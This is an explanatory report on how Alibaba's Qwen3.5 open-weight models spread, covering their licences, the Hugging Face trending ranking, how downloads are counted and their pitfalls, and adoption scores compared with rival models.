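# The uptake of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on Hugging Face and across chip makers

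## What is Qwen3.5, and how does an open model spread?

Qwen3.5 is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. The models take text, images and video as input and produce text. Eight of them are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers, up to hundreds of billions of them, that determine a model's answers) and run the model on their own hardware. Alibaba published these eight over two weeks, starting on 16 February 2026. It has since released newer models, Qwen3.6 in April and Qwen3.8 in August.

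Qwen is also the name of the Alibaba team that builds the models, and it has published open weights since 2023. For much of that time, the best-known open-weight family was Meta's Llama. Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in autumn 2025, some months after Meta's last Llama release. So Qwen already had a large audience when Qwen3.5 came out, and much of the software for running open models already supported earlier Qwen generations. Any 2026 total for "Qwen" combines several generations, so it doesn't directly show Qwen3.5's share.

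### The eight open models

Qwen released the models in three batches, starting with the largest model. The log in its repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, lists one very large model on 16 February, three medium-sized ones on 24 February and four small ones on 2 March. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* cites one tracker that dates the first release to 16 February and another that dates it to 17 February.

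| Model | Parameters in total | Parameters used per token | Release date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 16 February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 24 February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 24 February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | all | 24 February 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
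| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | all | 2 March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | all | 2 March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | all | 2 March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 billion | all | 2 March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three models with an "A" (for "active") in their names are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves computation, but an operator still has to store all 397 billion parameters of the largest model.

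The licence column relies mainly on the March version of the repository's front page, where Qwen (2026) put all of its open-weight models under Apache 2.0. Qwen's page for the 9B model and its model cards (the descriptions that accompany each set of files) for the 35B-A3B and 0.8B also list the licence as "apache-2.0". For the 122B-A10B, NVIDIA's *qwen / qwen3.5-122b-a10b* (2026) gives the same licence and confirms the date of 24 February. The front page now covers newer models too and no longer includes the blanket statement, and the largest Qwen3.8 model has stricter terms.

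Besides these eight, Qwen posted "base" versions of at least some sizes, including the 9B. A base model has gone through the long first stage of training but not the later stage that turns it into an assistant, and some developers prefer to build on it.

Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.5*, reports that the largest model scored 76.5 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 75.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the post lists the model at 76.4, compared with 80.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

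### The hosted versions

Almost every account of the family also mentions Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash, which are paid services. Customers send prompts to Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio and receive answers, but they don't get the model's files.

On the card for the 397B-A17B, Qwen describes Plus as the hosted version corresponding to that model, with built-in tools and the ability to handle a million tokens of text at once by default. The open model handles 262,144 without adjustment. Flash is the hosted version corresponding to the 35B-A3B. On release day, however, Alibaba (2026) wrote that the open model was "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus, as if the two were one product. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, called the naming a little confusing and described two releases, one open and one proprietary. He quoted the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, who called Plus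 a hosted version of the 397B model with a longer context, search and a code interpreter.

The card and Lin agree and are more specific than the press announcement, so this report follows their account. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, makes the same distinction, listing closed weights for both *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. It is less clear whether Alibaba serves exactly the weights it posted, and the word "corresponding" is vague.

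News coverage can blur the distinction between hosted models and downloadable ones. For example, The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* counts Flash as one of four models in the late-February expansion, alongside three that people can download. The distinction matters for measuring uptake because download counts include a student who downloads the 0.8B model once and never uses it again, but not a company that sends Plus a million requests a day.

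### What open weights and Apache 2.0 allow

Someone who has the weights can run the model without an internet connection, keep their data in-house, pay no fee per request, and change the parameters. Alibaba can stop offering a hosted model, but it has no practical way to recall files that people have already downloaded.

Apache 2.0, a software licence from January 2004, sets out what people may legally do with those files. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for training and running models, includes the full text in *Qwen3.5-9B*, its copy of the 9B model. The licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the work free of charge, including for commercial purposes, and grants a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. People who pass the work on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence gives no warranty and no right to Alibaba's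 trademarks.

The license also doesn't require anyone to publish their changes. A bank can adapt Qwen3.5 to its own documents and keep the result private, so a public count of adapted models will miss it.

Open weights don't make a model fully open, though. Outsiders can adapt the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch without knowing what it was trained on. Alibaba Cloud's release post describes the training data only by kind, as text in Chinese, English and other languages, scientific material, images and video. The team's earlier practice was similar. The OSAI Index, which grades how open AI models are, found that Qwen's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, had freely downloadable weights but undocumented training data.

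### From posted files to daily use

The 4B model is a good one to follow, because it is small enough for ordinary computers and people did a lot to it.

Qwen posted the model's files on 2 March 2026 in two places, the Hugging Face Hub and ModelScope. The Hub is the website where most open-weight models appear, each in its own repository of files. ModelScope is Alibaba's own platform, and Qwen recommends it to users who cannot reach the Hub. Changing a single setting makes common programs download the files from there instead. For the slightly larger 9B model, for example, Qwen lists 19.3 GB of files. Four weight files make up nearly all of that, and the rest is configuration, vocabulary, a conversation template and the licence.

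The Hub's download statistics count requests for a model's files, not people or installations. An automated test can add many downloads by fetching the model again every night, and a company can serve ten thousand employees from a single download. The figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, so they probably understate use in China.

Running the model requires an inference engine, software that loads the weights, carries out the model's calculations and returns its answers. The engine needs code for each model family's design, and Qwen3.5 uses an uncommon form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another. On the 4B card, Qwen told users of vLLM and SGLang, two engines that companies run on servers, to install the current development code, evidently because support was too new for the packaged releases. The short instructions that the Hub displays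 on the same page now install the ordinary packages, which opens the model to people who can type one command but aren't comfortable with development builds.

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its parameters in fewer bits. The original files use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so 4 billion parameters take up about 8 GB. At 8 bits the weights need roughly half the memory and at 4 bits roughly a quarter, though the model loses some accuracy. Outsiders do much of this work. In a discussion on the 4B model's page, *FP8 or NVFP4 quantization, please*, a user asked Unsloth and NVIDIA for a version in one of those two compact formats. Another user replied that their group had needed the same thing and had made it. The group had copied the layout of Qwen's own 8-bit releases, so that any engine able to run those could run theirs, and had checked the result against the original weights,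 finding a largest relative error of 3.6%. vLLM's documentation lists three quantised versions of the 4B model from the software company Red Hat, two at 8 bits and one with 4-bit weights.

Models for personal computers usually come in the GGUF format, which llama.cpp and similar programs read. The largest model, 397B-A17B, takes up 807 GB in its original form, but the day after its release Willison found GGUF versions from Unsloth that ranged from 94.2 to 462 GB. The smallest is less than an eighth of the original size, which is still too large for nearly all laptops but fits on a well-equipped workstation. People download these files from Unsloth's repository instead of Qwen's, so downloads of a single model are split across many separate counts.

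Some developers also change what the model can do. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal questions or a company's support tickets. An adapter has a similar effect, but it adds a small file of extra parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Qwen points users to three outside toolkits for this work. A derivative is any model made from another in one of these ways or by converting its format.

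The Hub links derivatives to their parents in a "model tree", using a line in the model card where the uploader names the model they started from. For example, ONNX Community's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-Text-ONNX* converts the smallest Qwen3.5 model into another file format. Its tree runs from Qwen's base version through the finished 0.8B model to a group of 109 quantised versions, including this one. It has an empty description and had 759 downloads in the previous month, but it counts as one derivative, just as a model that thousands of people use every day would.

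Finally, someone runs the model. On a laptop, that usually means using llama.cpp or, on Apple's own chips, Apple's MLX software. On a company server, it means using an engine such as vLLM and one or more graphics processors (GPUs), and the cost depends on the model's size. Qwen's sample command for the 4B model uses one GPU, while its command for the 397B-A17B spreads the model over eight. Dell's catalogue of Hub models lists only one type of server for the 397B-A17B, the largest model, but three types of server and a desktop machine for the 27B.

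The third option is to let someone else run the model. The licence allows resale, so cloud firms other than Alibaba can sell access to the open models. NVIDIA added the 122B-A10B to its hosted trial service on 6 March, ten days after the weights appeared. Customers of such services may never visit the Hub, and one copy of the files can serve them all.

### Evidence of uptake

Each stage of this path leaves different evidence, and claims about the uptake of Qwen3.5 draw on three kinds. A ranking on the Hub can show that a model drew more of a particular sort of attention than its rivals at a particular moment. Download counts can show how often people and machines requested the files, and derivative counts can show how many further models developers published. Hardware support, meaning a chip maker's statement, code or instructions for running the model, can show where Qwen3.5 can run, but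 not whether anyone runs it there.

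## Which Hugging Face ranking did Qwen3.5 top on 24 February 2026?

Qwen3.5 almost certainly topped the Hub's trending list, which ranks models mainly by the likes they received in roughly the past week. This is an inference, because the first news reports didn't name the list, but the Hub's other rankings fit the facts badly.

### The claim as first made

The earliest traceable account is GMT8 Press' *One Thousand Quests 3.5, Hugging Face, and the top ten open source* (2026), dated 24 February. ("One Thousand Quests" is a literal translation of Qianwen, Qwen's Chinese name.) GMT8 Press reported that Hugging Face released a new ranking of open-source large models that day, with Qwen3.5 in first place. Chinese teams, including Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, made eight of the top ten models. The article called Qwen3.5 the most popular open model among AI developers worldwide, but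 it didn't explain what the ranking measured.

The claim concerns one model in the Qwen3.5 family. GMT8 Press described a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. A day later, *阿里开源三款中型千问3.5新模型* (崔, 2026), a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, identified the model that had reached the top as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. On 24 February that model was eight days old, and none of the smaller models had been out for more than a day.

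Similar announcements had appeared in 2025. In April, TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni tops Hugging Face's open-source AI model list* (2025) reported that Hugging Face had updated its rankings and put Qwen2.5-Omni first. In September, Zhitong's *Alibaba Tongyi's 7 major models dominate the top ten global open-source rankings* (2025) reported the same for Qwen3-Omni. Both articles and the February one call Hugging Face the world's largest AI open-source community, and none identifies the list. All three may draw on Alibaba's publicity material, but this is a guess.

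### Ruling out the other rankings

First place in February 2026 can't have been a test result, because Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their scores on a fixed set of tests, had closed in March 2025. The Star's *Alibaba’s large language model tops global ranking of AI developer platform* (2024) reported that Alibaba's models led the leaderboard in June 2024, when it moved to a harder set of tests. On 14 March 2025 the Hugging Face staff member burtenshaw announced that it was "completed, retired, dead", and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the profile of the company's evaluation team, now lists it as an archived project that had evaluated more than 11,000 models. Less than three weeks after it closed, TechNode wrote that Qwen2.5-Omni "outperformed" the models ranked below it, which could easily give the impression that the ranking was based on test results.

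That leaves three ways of sorting the models on the Hub: by downloads, by total likes and by trend.

Qwen3.5 probably did not top the download ranking. Hugging Face analysed activity on the Hub from January to August 2026 and found that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A model that didn't make the top 25 over those months is very unlikely to have been first eight days after its release.

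A ranking by total likes doesn't fit either. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 already had 12,468 likes by July 2025, so Qwen3.5 would have needed more than that in eight days to rank first. Even the later model that holds the record for the fastest rise, Qwen3.8-27B, took a month to collect a little over 13,000.

The trending list has neither problem, because a new model doesn't have to catch up with years of accumulated likes or downloads. The large Chinese share also fits the trending list. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that most trending models created in 2025 came from China or were built on a Chinese model. In August 2025, 周's *中国“霸榜”全球开源大模型* counted nine Chinese models in a Hugging Face top ten, so eight in February 2026 was not a breakthrough.

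In August 2026, the Qwen team itself posted that Qwen3.8-27B was the top trending model on Hugging Face, according to 华尔街见闻's *阿里Qwen3.8-27B 成为 Hugging Face 上排名第一的热门模型*. About a month later, the same model led by total likes.

### How the trending order works

The exact formula for the trending order doesn't appear to be public. In the Hugging Face forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether the order depends on downloads, updates or likes. Another user replied that the formula was "probably not publicized" and that staff might explain it if they saw the question.

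Sylvain Lesage, a Hugging Face staff member, set up a script that saved the top 20 trending models every day, and published the results as a dataset on Hugging Face. In the dataset's description, he explained in general terms that the trending list reflects the likes users gave in the last week. He also warned, without referring to Qwen, that some people might be tempted to generate fake likes. Lesage wrote this in 2024 or earlier, so the method could have changed since.

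A later snapshot of the Hub makes it possible to check. It covers about 1.86 million models as they stood around 12 July 2025, and someone posted it as a table on Hugging Face. For each model it gives the total likes, the downloads and a "trending score", the number that appears to set the order. A few rows show the pattern:

| Model | Repository created | Total likes | Trending score | Downloads |
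|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 11 July 2025 | 479 | 479 | 13,356 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 8 July 2025 | 351 | 351 | 21,863 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 28 June 2025 | 569 | 367 | 33,839 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 28 May 2025 | 1,568 | 247 | 230,863 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12,468 | 45 | 880,972 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | by March 2022 | 3,647 | 29 | 91,060,319 |

For models a few days old, the score equals the total number of likes. For older models it is lower, and for DeepSeek-R1 it is a tiny fraction of the total. This pattern is consistent with a count of recent likes. Downloads seem to have little or no effect, since the model with 91 million downloads has the lowest score in the table.

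The score doesn't perfectly match "likes in the last week". The model AQUA-7B, whose repository was about six days old, had 68 likes but a score of 61. The window may be slightly shorter than seven days, Hugging Face may leave out some likes, or the two numbers may come from slightly different moments, and we can't tell which from the snapshot. But the data fit Lesage's description closely enough to make "recent likes, over about a week" a reasonable working definition.

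Under this definition, a model starts to fall in the ranking about a week after its launch unless new likes replace the old ones. In the snapshot, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking was two weeks old, and about a third of its likes no longer counted toward its score. For FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, at six weeks, more than four fifths no longer counted. TechNode's top three from 2 April 2025 were Qwen2.5-Omni, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and SpatialLM-Llama-1B, and by mid-July none of them was in the top 45. A very well-known model can stay in the ranking longer at a lower position. DeepSeek-R1 was still 29th almost six months after its release.

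24 February was close to the best possible day for Qwen3.5 to be ranked. A seven-day window ending that day would start on 17 or 18 February, so it would include nearly all the attention that followed the release on the 16th.

The list also ranks individual repositories, not model families, so one developer can hold several places at once. Zhitong counted seven Alibaba models in the top ten in September 2025. According to a report from early March 2026, Qwen3.5 models held the top four places. This is plausible because Qwen had just posted its seven smaller models, each of which collected its own likes, but it is unconfirmed. Checking it would require a saved copy of that day's list, like those Lesage's script produced.

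### What first place shows

First place on 24 February most likely means that, over about a week, more Hub users clicked "like" on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B than on any other model. That is a real achievement. The Hub already held more than 2.4 million public model repositories at the start of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), and several strong Chinese models were on the list at the time. But a small number of people can be enough to put a model first, as 479 likes did in the July 2025 snapshot. The winning total in February 2026 may have been much higher, but GMT8 Press didn't report it, and without that figure the description "most popular among AI developers worldwide" goes far beyond what the list can support.

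Users can also like a model without downloading or running it, and few of the people who liked this one can have had the hardware for its 807 GB of files. Some may have been bookmarking it, congratulating the team, or hoping for a smaller version.

In Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis, only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022. theCUBE Research, which reports the same comparison, attributes the small overlap to timing, because likes cluster around major launches, while downloads cluster around smaller and older models that companies have already built into their systems.

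The clearest example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search program can find others with a similar meaning. It doesn't chat or write code, and few people would be excited by it. The AI Wire puts its downloads at 1.55 billion in seven months, against 5,156 likes, or about 300,000 downloads per like. In the July 2025 snapshot, the newly released Kimi-K2-Instruct had about 28 per like. Automated systems presumably account for much of the traffic for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but the traffic still suggests that a great deal of software depends on the model, which the trending list barely reflects.

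The absence of 2026 models from the download top 25 doesn't show that people ignored Qwen3.5 after its launch. However useful people found it, a model with 397 billion parameters was never likely to match the downloads of a small embedding model that takes seconds to fetch. A model released in February also had less time to accumulate downloads than one that thousands of programs already used in January. The comparison does show that a high rank by likes is a very poor guide to a model's rank by downloads. Hugging Face used total likes, which build up over years, and the trending list, which covers about a week, is even more sensitive to launches.

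### The later record for total likes

Alibaba later took first place in the more durable ranking with a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, which it released on 14 August 2026 as a successor to the Qwen3.5 model of the same size. 金融界's *Qwen3.8-27B成为Hugging Face史上最受欢迎开源模型，一句提示词即可生成网页* (2026) reports that the model became the most-liked in the Hub's history on 16 September, passing the image generator FLUX.1, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K3 and Meta's Llama 3.

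The figures for this record are much better than those for February. Hugging Face reported more than 13,000 likes in the first month, the fastest rise of any model on the platform, and nearly 19,000 in less than three months. These numbers come from its autumn report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised on 1 December in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026) gives similar numbers and the same date for first place.

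About two thirds of the model's likes arrived in the first month, and the following two months together added fewer than 6,000. Likes stay in the total, so the model keeps its place until another overtakes it, whereas a model at the top of the trending list needs new likes every week to stay there.

Some coverage of Qwen3.8-27B may have confused the Hub's most-liked and trending rankings. EconoTimes writes that the model was among the Hub's five most-liked within 48 hours of its release. At least five models had more than 4,000 likes by July 2025, so Qwen3.8-27B would have needed more than 4,000 in two days. That is possible, since it reached 13,000 in a month, but it was more likely in the trending top five.

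The difference is also unclear from the headlines. In February, GMT8 Press called Qwen3.5 the most popular open model among the world's developers, and in September, 金融界 called Qwen3.8-27B the most popular open model in the community's history. Only the September claim refers to a total that a model keeps after its launch week.

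## How often was Qwen3.5 downloaded, and what does a download count?

In their first 60 days, the four Qwen3.5 models with published counts each had between 3.2 and 12.7 million downloads on the Hub. All four were well ahead of the usual pace for a successful model of their size, although several rivals among the larger models did even better. These counts don't measure how many people used Qwen3.5, because a download is often just a program checking a small settings file.

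### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for one small file that nearly every user's software needs. A model's repository can hold dozens of files, and counting them all would make a model look more popular just because its developer had split the weights into more pieces. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the counted file is config.json, a short text file describing the model's structure, or one of three similar settings files. Software libraries with a different layout can have their own rule.

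The count includes both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only information about it, such as its size or version. So an engineer who transfers all 807 GB of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B adds one download, and so does a program that checks whether a file of a few kilobytes has changed.

HEAD requests can add many downloads to the count. Hugging Face's Python library stores a model on disk after its first use, but unless the user switches on offline mode, it normally contacts the Hub at each start to check for a newer version. A developer who restarts a program thirty times in an afternoon can therefore add thirty downloads while transferring the weights once. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak described a private model that showed 11 downloads although its owner had only looked at the page. A staff member explained that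 the hosted demo on the page loaded the model in the background, and each load raised the counter.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download. The documentation for models includes no such rule, so repeated requests from one machine apparently all count.

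For GGUF repositories, Hugging Face counts every file downloaded, because each one contains everything a program needs to run the model. Someone who copies a whole repository with twenty quantised versions adds twenty downloads, though most people take just one. Download counts for Unsloth's GGUF conversions and Qwen's original files therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

The Hub gives two totals for each model. The number on the model's page covers the last 30 days, and it can fall when a busy day drops out of the window. The all-time total, which programs can request from the Hub, should in principle only rise, but in June 2026 it fell. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who saved the totals each day reported these figures:

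| Model | All-time total, 8 June 2026 | All-time total, 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

A Hugging Face staff member replied that the team was working on this known issue, but didn't give a cause. People were presumably still downloading all three models during those five days, so the correction must have been larger than the visible drop. An error of about 10% doesn't change the broad picture for Qwen3.5, but it is a good reason to ignore small differences between models.

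Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* gives organisations on its paid plans daily download records for their own models. Anyone else who wants daily figures has to save the public totals each day, as the forum user did, or get data from Hugging Face directly.

### What inflates the count, and what it misses

Automated testing probably adds many downloads to the counts of small models. Software projects run tests whenever someone changes the code, and tests for an inference engine may load a real model each time. Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, gives this as a reason some small models have download counts far above the rest. Nathan Lambert writes Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, and started the ATOM Project, which tracks how widely people adopt them.

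The effect could be especially strong for Qwen3.5. The ATOM Project notes that developers may download small models with a new architecture as test cases, and Qwen3.5 uses an uncommon form of attention. A developer checking that an engine handles this design correctly needs a model that uses it, and the 0.8B, 2B and 4B models need the fewest resources to load of any in the family.

But the tests would have to run on a huge scale to account for most of the total. The 4B model averaged about 105,000 downloads a day over its first 60 days, equivalent to a thousand projects each loading it 105 times a day. Large companies and busy open-source projects could produce a good part of this traffic, but the public count doesn't distinguish test downloads from others.

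Other automated traffic adds to the count. Crawlers request files to build indexes of models. A company that starts extra servers at busy times may download the same model to each one. Coding agents, programs in which an AI model writes and runs code, now call the Hub directly, according to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis. The published counting rule also doesn't exclude repeated requests made to inflate the number, although Hugging Face may filter some of this traffic without saying so.

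The 397B-A17B must have far fewer installations than downloads. It had 6.4 million downloads after 90 days, and Qwen's sample command for running it uses eight GPUs. If each download were a separate installation, they would need more than 50 million GPUs. Quantised versions need fewer, but even two GPUs per installation would give an implausible total. Most of these requests must be repeated checks, tests, partial downloads or repeated loads by the same operators.

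The count also misses a lot of use. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports Hugging Face's caution that Hub downloads leave out paid API access, private deployments and models obtained from other platforms, such as ModelScope. According to an answer in another forum thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, fetching only the weight files, without the settings file, doesn't raise the count either.

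Qwen's own totals also leave out copies that other organisations publish. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-NVFP4*, a 4-bit version of the largest model, had 292,392 downloads in a month, and Intel's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound* had 37,461.

These errors don't fully cancel out. Testing probably inflates the small models' counts most, while the use that the Hub misses is probably concentrated in China and in large companies. Comparing two models of similar size, at the same age and on the same platform, reduces the problem because both counts contain similar errors. Comparing the 0.8B with the 397B, or Qwen3.5's Hub downloads with its total use, is less reliable.

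Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* relies on download counts but calls them "a very noisy metric", though also the best one available. Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used internal Hugging Face records with duplicates removed. They also built a public dashboard from the ordinary counts and describe its results as only slightly different. That is mildly reassuring about broad comparisons between countries and developers. It is much less reassuring about a single small model, where one large testing system could add a noticeable share of the downloads.

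### Comparing models of different sizes

Small models account for most downloads. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion had 1%. The language models that the ATOM Project tracked in January 2026 had roughly 2 billion downloads, of which more than 1.4 billion were of models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lambert attributes this partly to the larger number of small models. When he compared only the ten most downloaded models at each size, the typical small model had about four times as many downloads as the typical model above 100 billion parameters.

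The ATOM Project tracks about 1,500 hand-picked language models. It excludes embedding models and GGUF and MLX conversions so that the list mainly reflects models released as new work. It takes daily snapshots of download totals, filters out outliers, and sorts the models into seven size classes: under 1 billion parameters, 1–5, 7–9, 10–50, 50–100, 100–250, and over 250 billion.

To compare a new model with others in its class, the project uses the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

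RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m had t days after its release, and C₁₀(b, t) is the number that the tenth-ranked model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. A score of 1 means the model had as many downloads as the tenth-ranked one at that age, and a score of 4 means it had four times as many. The project calculates scores at 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days.

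For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had about 258,000 downloads after 7 days and a score of 4.22. Dividing the downloads by the score gives a cutoff of about 61,000. Kimi K2.5, a model in the same class from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about 100,000 downloads at that age. Dividing that by 61,000 gives 1.64, its published score.

The cutoff varies a lot between size classes. At 7 days it is about 24,000 downloads for models with 1–5 billion parameters, 79,000 for those with 10–50 billion, and 22,000 for those with 100–250 billion. The small-model cutoff then rises to 500,000 at 30 days and 1.5 million at 60. A small model with a good first week can still fall below the later cutoffs if other people don't build it into their software.

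The project uses the tenth-ranked model because a few hugely successful models distort the average but barely affect the tenth-ranked count. Lambert's example is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had 50.5 million downloads at 30 days and raised the average for its class from 0.57 million to 5.51 million.

The project has changed the definition since introducing it. Under the January 2026 version, which divided by the median of the ten most downloaded models in the class, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 43 at 7 days. Under the current version, which uses a larger pool of candidates and data from May 2026, it scores 19.19 for the same 0.4 million downloads. Scores from early 2026 are not comparable with the ones below.

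### Qwen3.5's results

The ATOM Project's May 2026 figures cover four of the eight Qwen3.5 models. Each cell gives cumulative downloads, with the score in brackets. A dash means the model had not yet reached that age.

| Model | Size class (parameters) | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5 billion | 166,000 (6.97) | 751,000 (8.93) | 2.4m (4.80) | 6.3m (4.09) | – |
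| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50 billion | 822,000 (10.44) | 2.1m (12.13) | 5.0m (8.01) | 12.7m (8.75) | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250 billion | 165,000 (7.38) | 381,000 (4.92) | 1.5m (7.27) | 3.2m (6.71) | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250 billion | 429,000 (19.19) | 788,000 (10.18) | 2.7m (13.09) | 6.5m (13.68) | 10.3m (21.68) |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 100–250 billion | 379,000 (16.96) | 1.5m (19.38) | 3.1m (14.94) | 5.2m (10.96) | – |
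| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | over 250 billion | 258,000 (4.22) | 1.2m (10.72) | 2.2m (10.10) | 4.2m (5.74) | 6.4m (5.85) |
| GLM-5 | over 250 billion | 362,000 (5.93) | 759,000 (6.78) | 4.4m (20.21) | 6.6m (9.07) | 8.1m (7.43) |
| Kimi K2.5 | over 250 billion | 100,000 (1.64) | 463,000 (4.14) | 1.4m (6.43) | 5.6m (7.66) | 10.4m (9.55) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | over 250 billion | 25,000 (0.41) | 61,000 (0.55) | 114,000 (0.52) | 339,000 (0.46) | 648,000 (0.59) |

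The 35B-A3B did best, with twice as many downloads at 60 days as the 4B, although it has almost nine times as many parameters and small models are usually downloaded more. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 3, a 30-billion-parameter model in the same class, had 3.0 million downloads at 60 days, less than a quarter of the 35B-A3B's total. One plausible reason for the 35B-A3B's popularity is that it uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it runs fast for its size, and a quantised version fits on a good personal computer.

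Its downloads also rose, from 5.0 million in the first 30 days to 7.7 million in the next 30. Downloads driven by launch-week curiosity would have fallen, so the growth suggests that people were building the model into systems that load it regularly, although it doesn't show how many such systems there were.

The 4B's result is good but less remarkable. It had 6.3 million downloads at 60 days, while DeepSeek OCR, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text from images, had 9.4 million. Qwen posted the small models on 2 March. The next day, in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) wondered how they would do relative to Qwen3, since the new architecture was difficult for some open-source tools. A score of 4.09 at 60 days rules out a failure, but it doesn't show how the small models did relative to Qwen3, because test downloads may have made up for those lost from users who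 stayed with the older models, and the project published no matching scores for the small Qwen3 models.

The larger models faced stronger competition. At 60 days, the 122B-A10B had about half as many downloads as GPT-OSS 120B and about three fifths as many as NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Both are American models of similar size, so this is about as fair a comparison as the data allow.

The 397B-A17B, which reached the top of the trending list, was never clearly the most downloaded new model of its size. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in the same month and had 40% more downloads in its first week. The Qwen model was ahead of GLM-5 at 14 days but behind again at 30. Kimi K2.5 started much more slowly but had overtaken the Qwen model by day 60, and at 90 days it had 10.4 million downloads, compared with 6.4 million for the Qwen model. The Qwen model had roughly 2 million downloads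 in each of its first three months.

A model with a low early score can still reach a very high total soon afterwards. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the cutoff for its first 90 days and had 648,000 downloads at the end of them. The ATOM Project's list of all-time totals from 23 May 2026, when the model was less than 180 days old, puts it at 16 million, fourth among models of its size. A few large systems may have started requesting it every day, or the two totals may cover different sets of repositories.

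The metric may also favor new models somewhat. It compares models at the same age, but many of the reference models are from 2023 or 2024, when the Hub had much less traffic. Llama 2 and Mixtral, for example, still appear among the most downloaded models in their classes. A model launched in 2026 also gets downloads from the users and automated systems that have arrived since. The growth in traffic can't explain the 35B-A3B's large lead over Nemotron Nano 3, because the two launched only months apart, but it is a reason to trust comparisons with recent rivals more than the score itself.

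### Why the largest model has two totals

In the ATOM Project's list of all-time totals, the 397B-A17B has 3.8 million downloads and ranks tenth in its class. The scores table shows a higher figure, 6.4 million, for the model's first 90 days, even though that period ended on 17 May, six days before the date of the list.

The gap exists because the project adds up downloads of a model's official formats for the scores, but counts each repository separately in the list. The list therefore has entries such as "GLM-5-FP8", an 8-bit version of GLM-5. Qwen also published its model in several formats, including quantised ones, each in its own repository. So at least 2.6 million of the 6.4 million downloads, or about 40%, were for formats other than the original, which makes sense for a model this large.

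The share was even higher for GLM-5. Its 8-bit version has 7.9 million downloads on the list, nearly as many as the 8.1 million that all its official formats had combined at 90 days.

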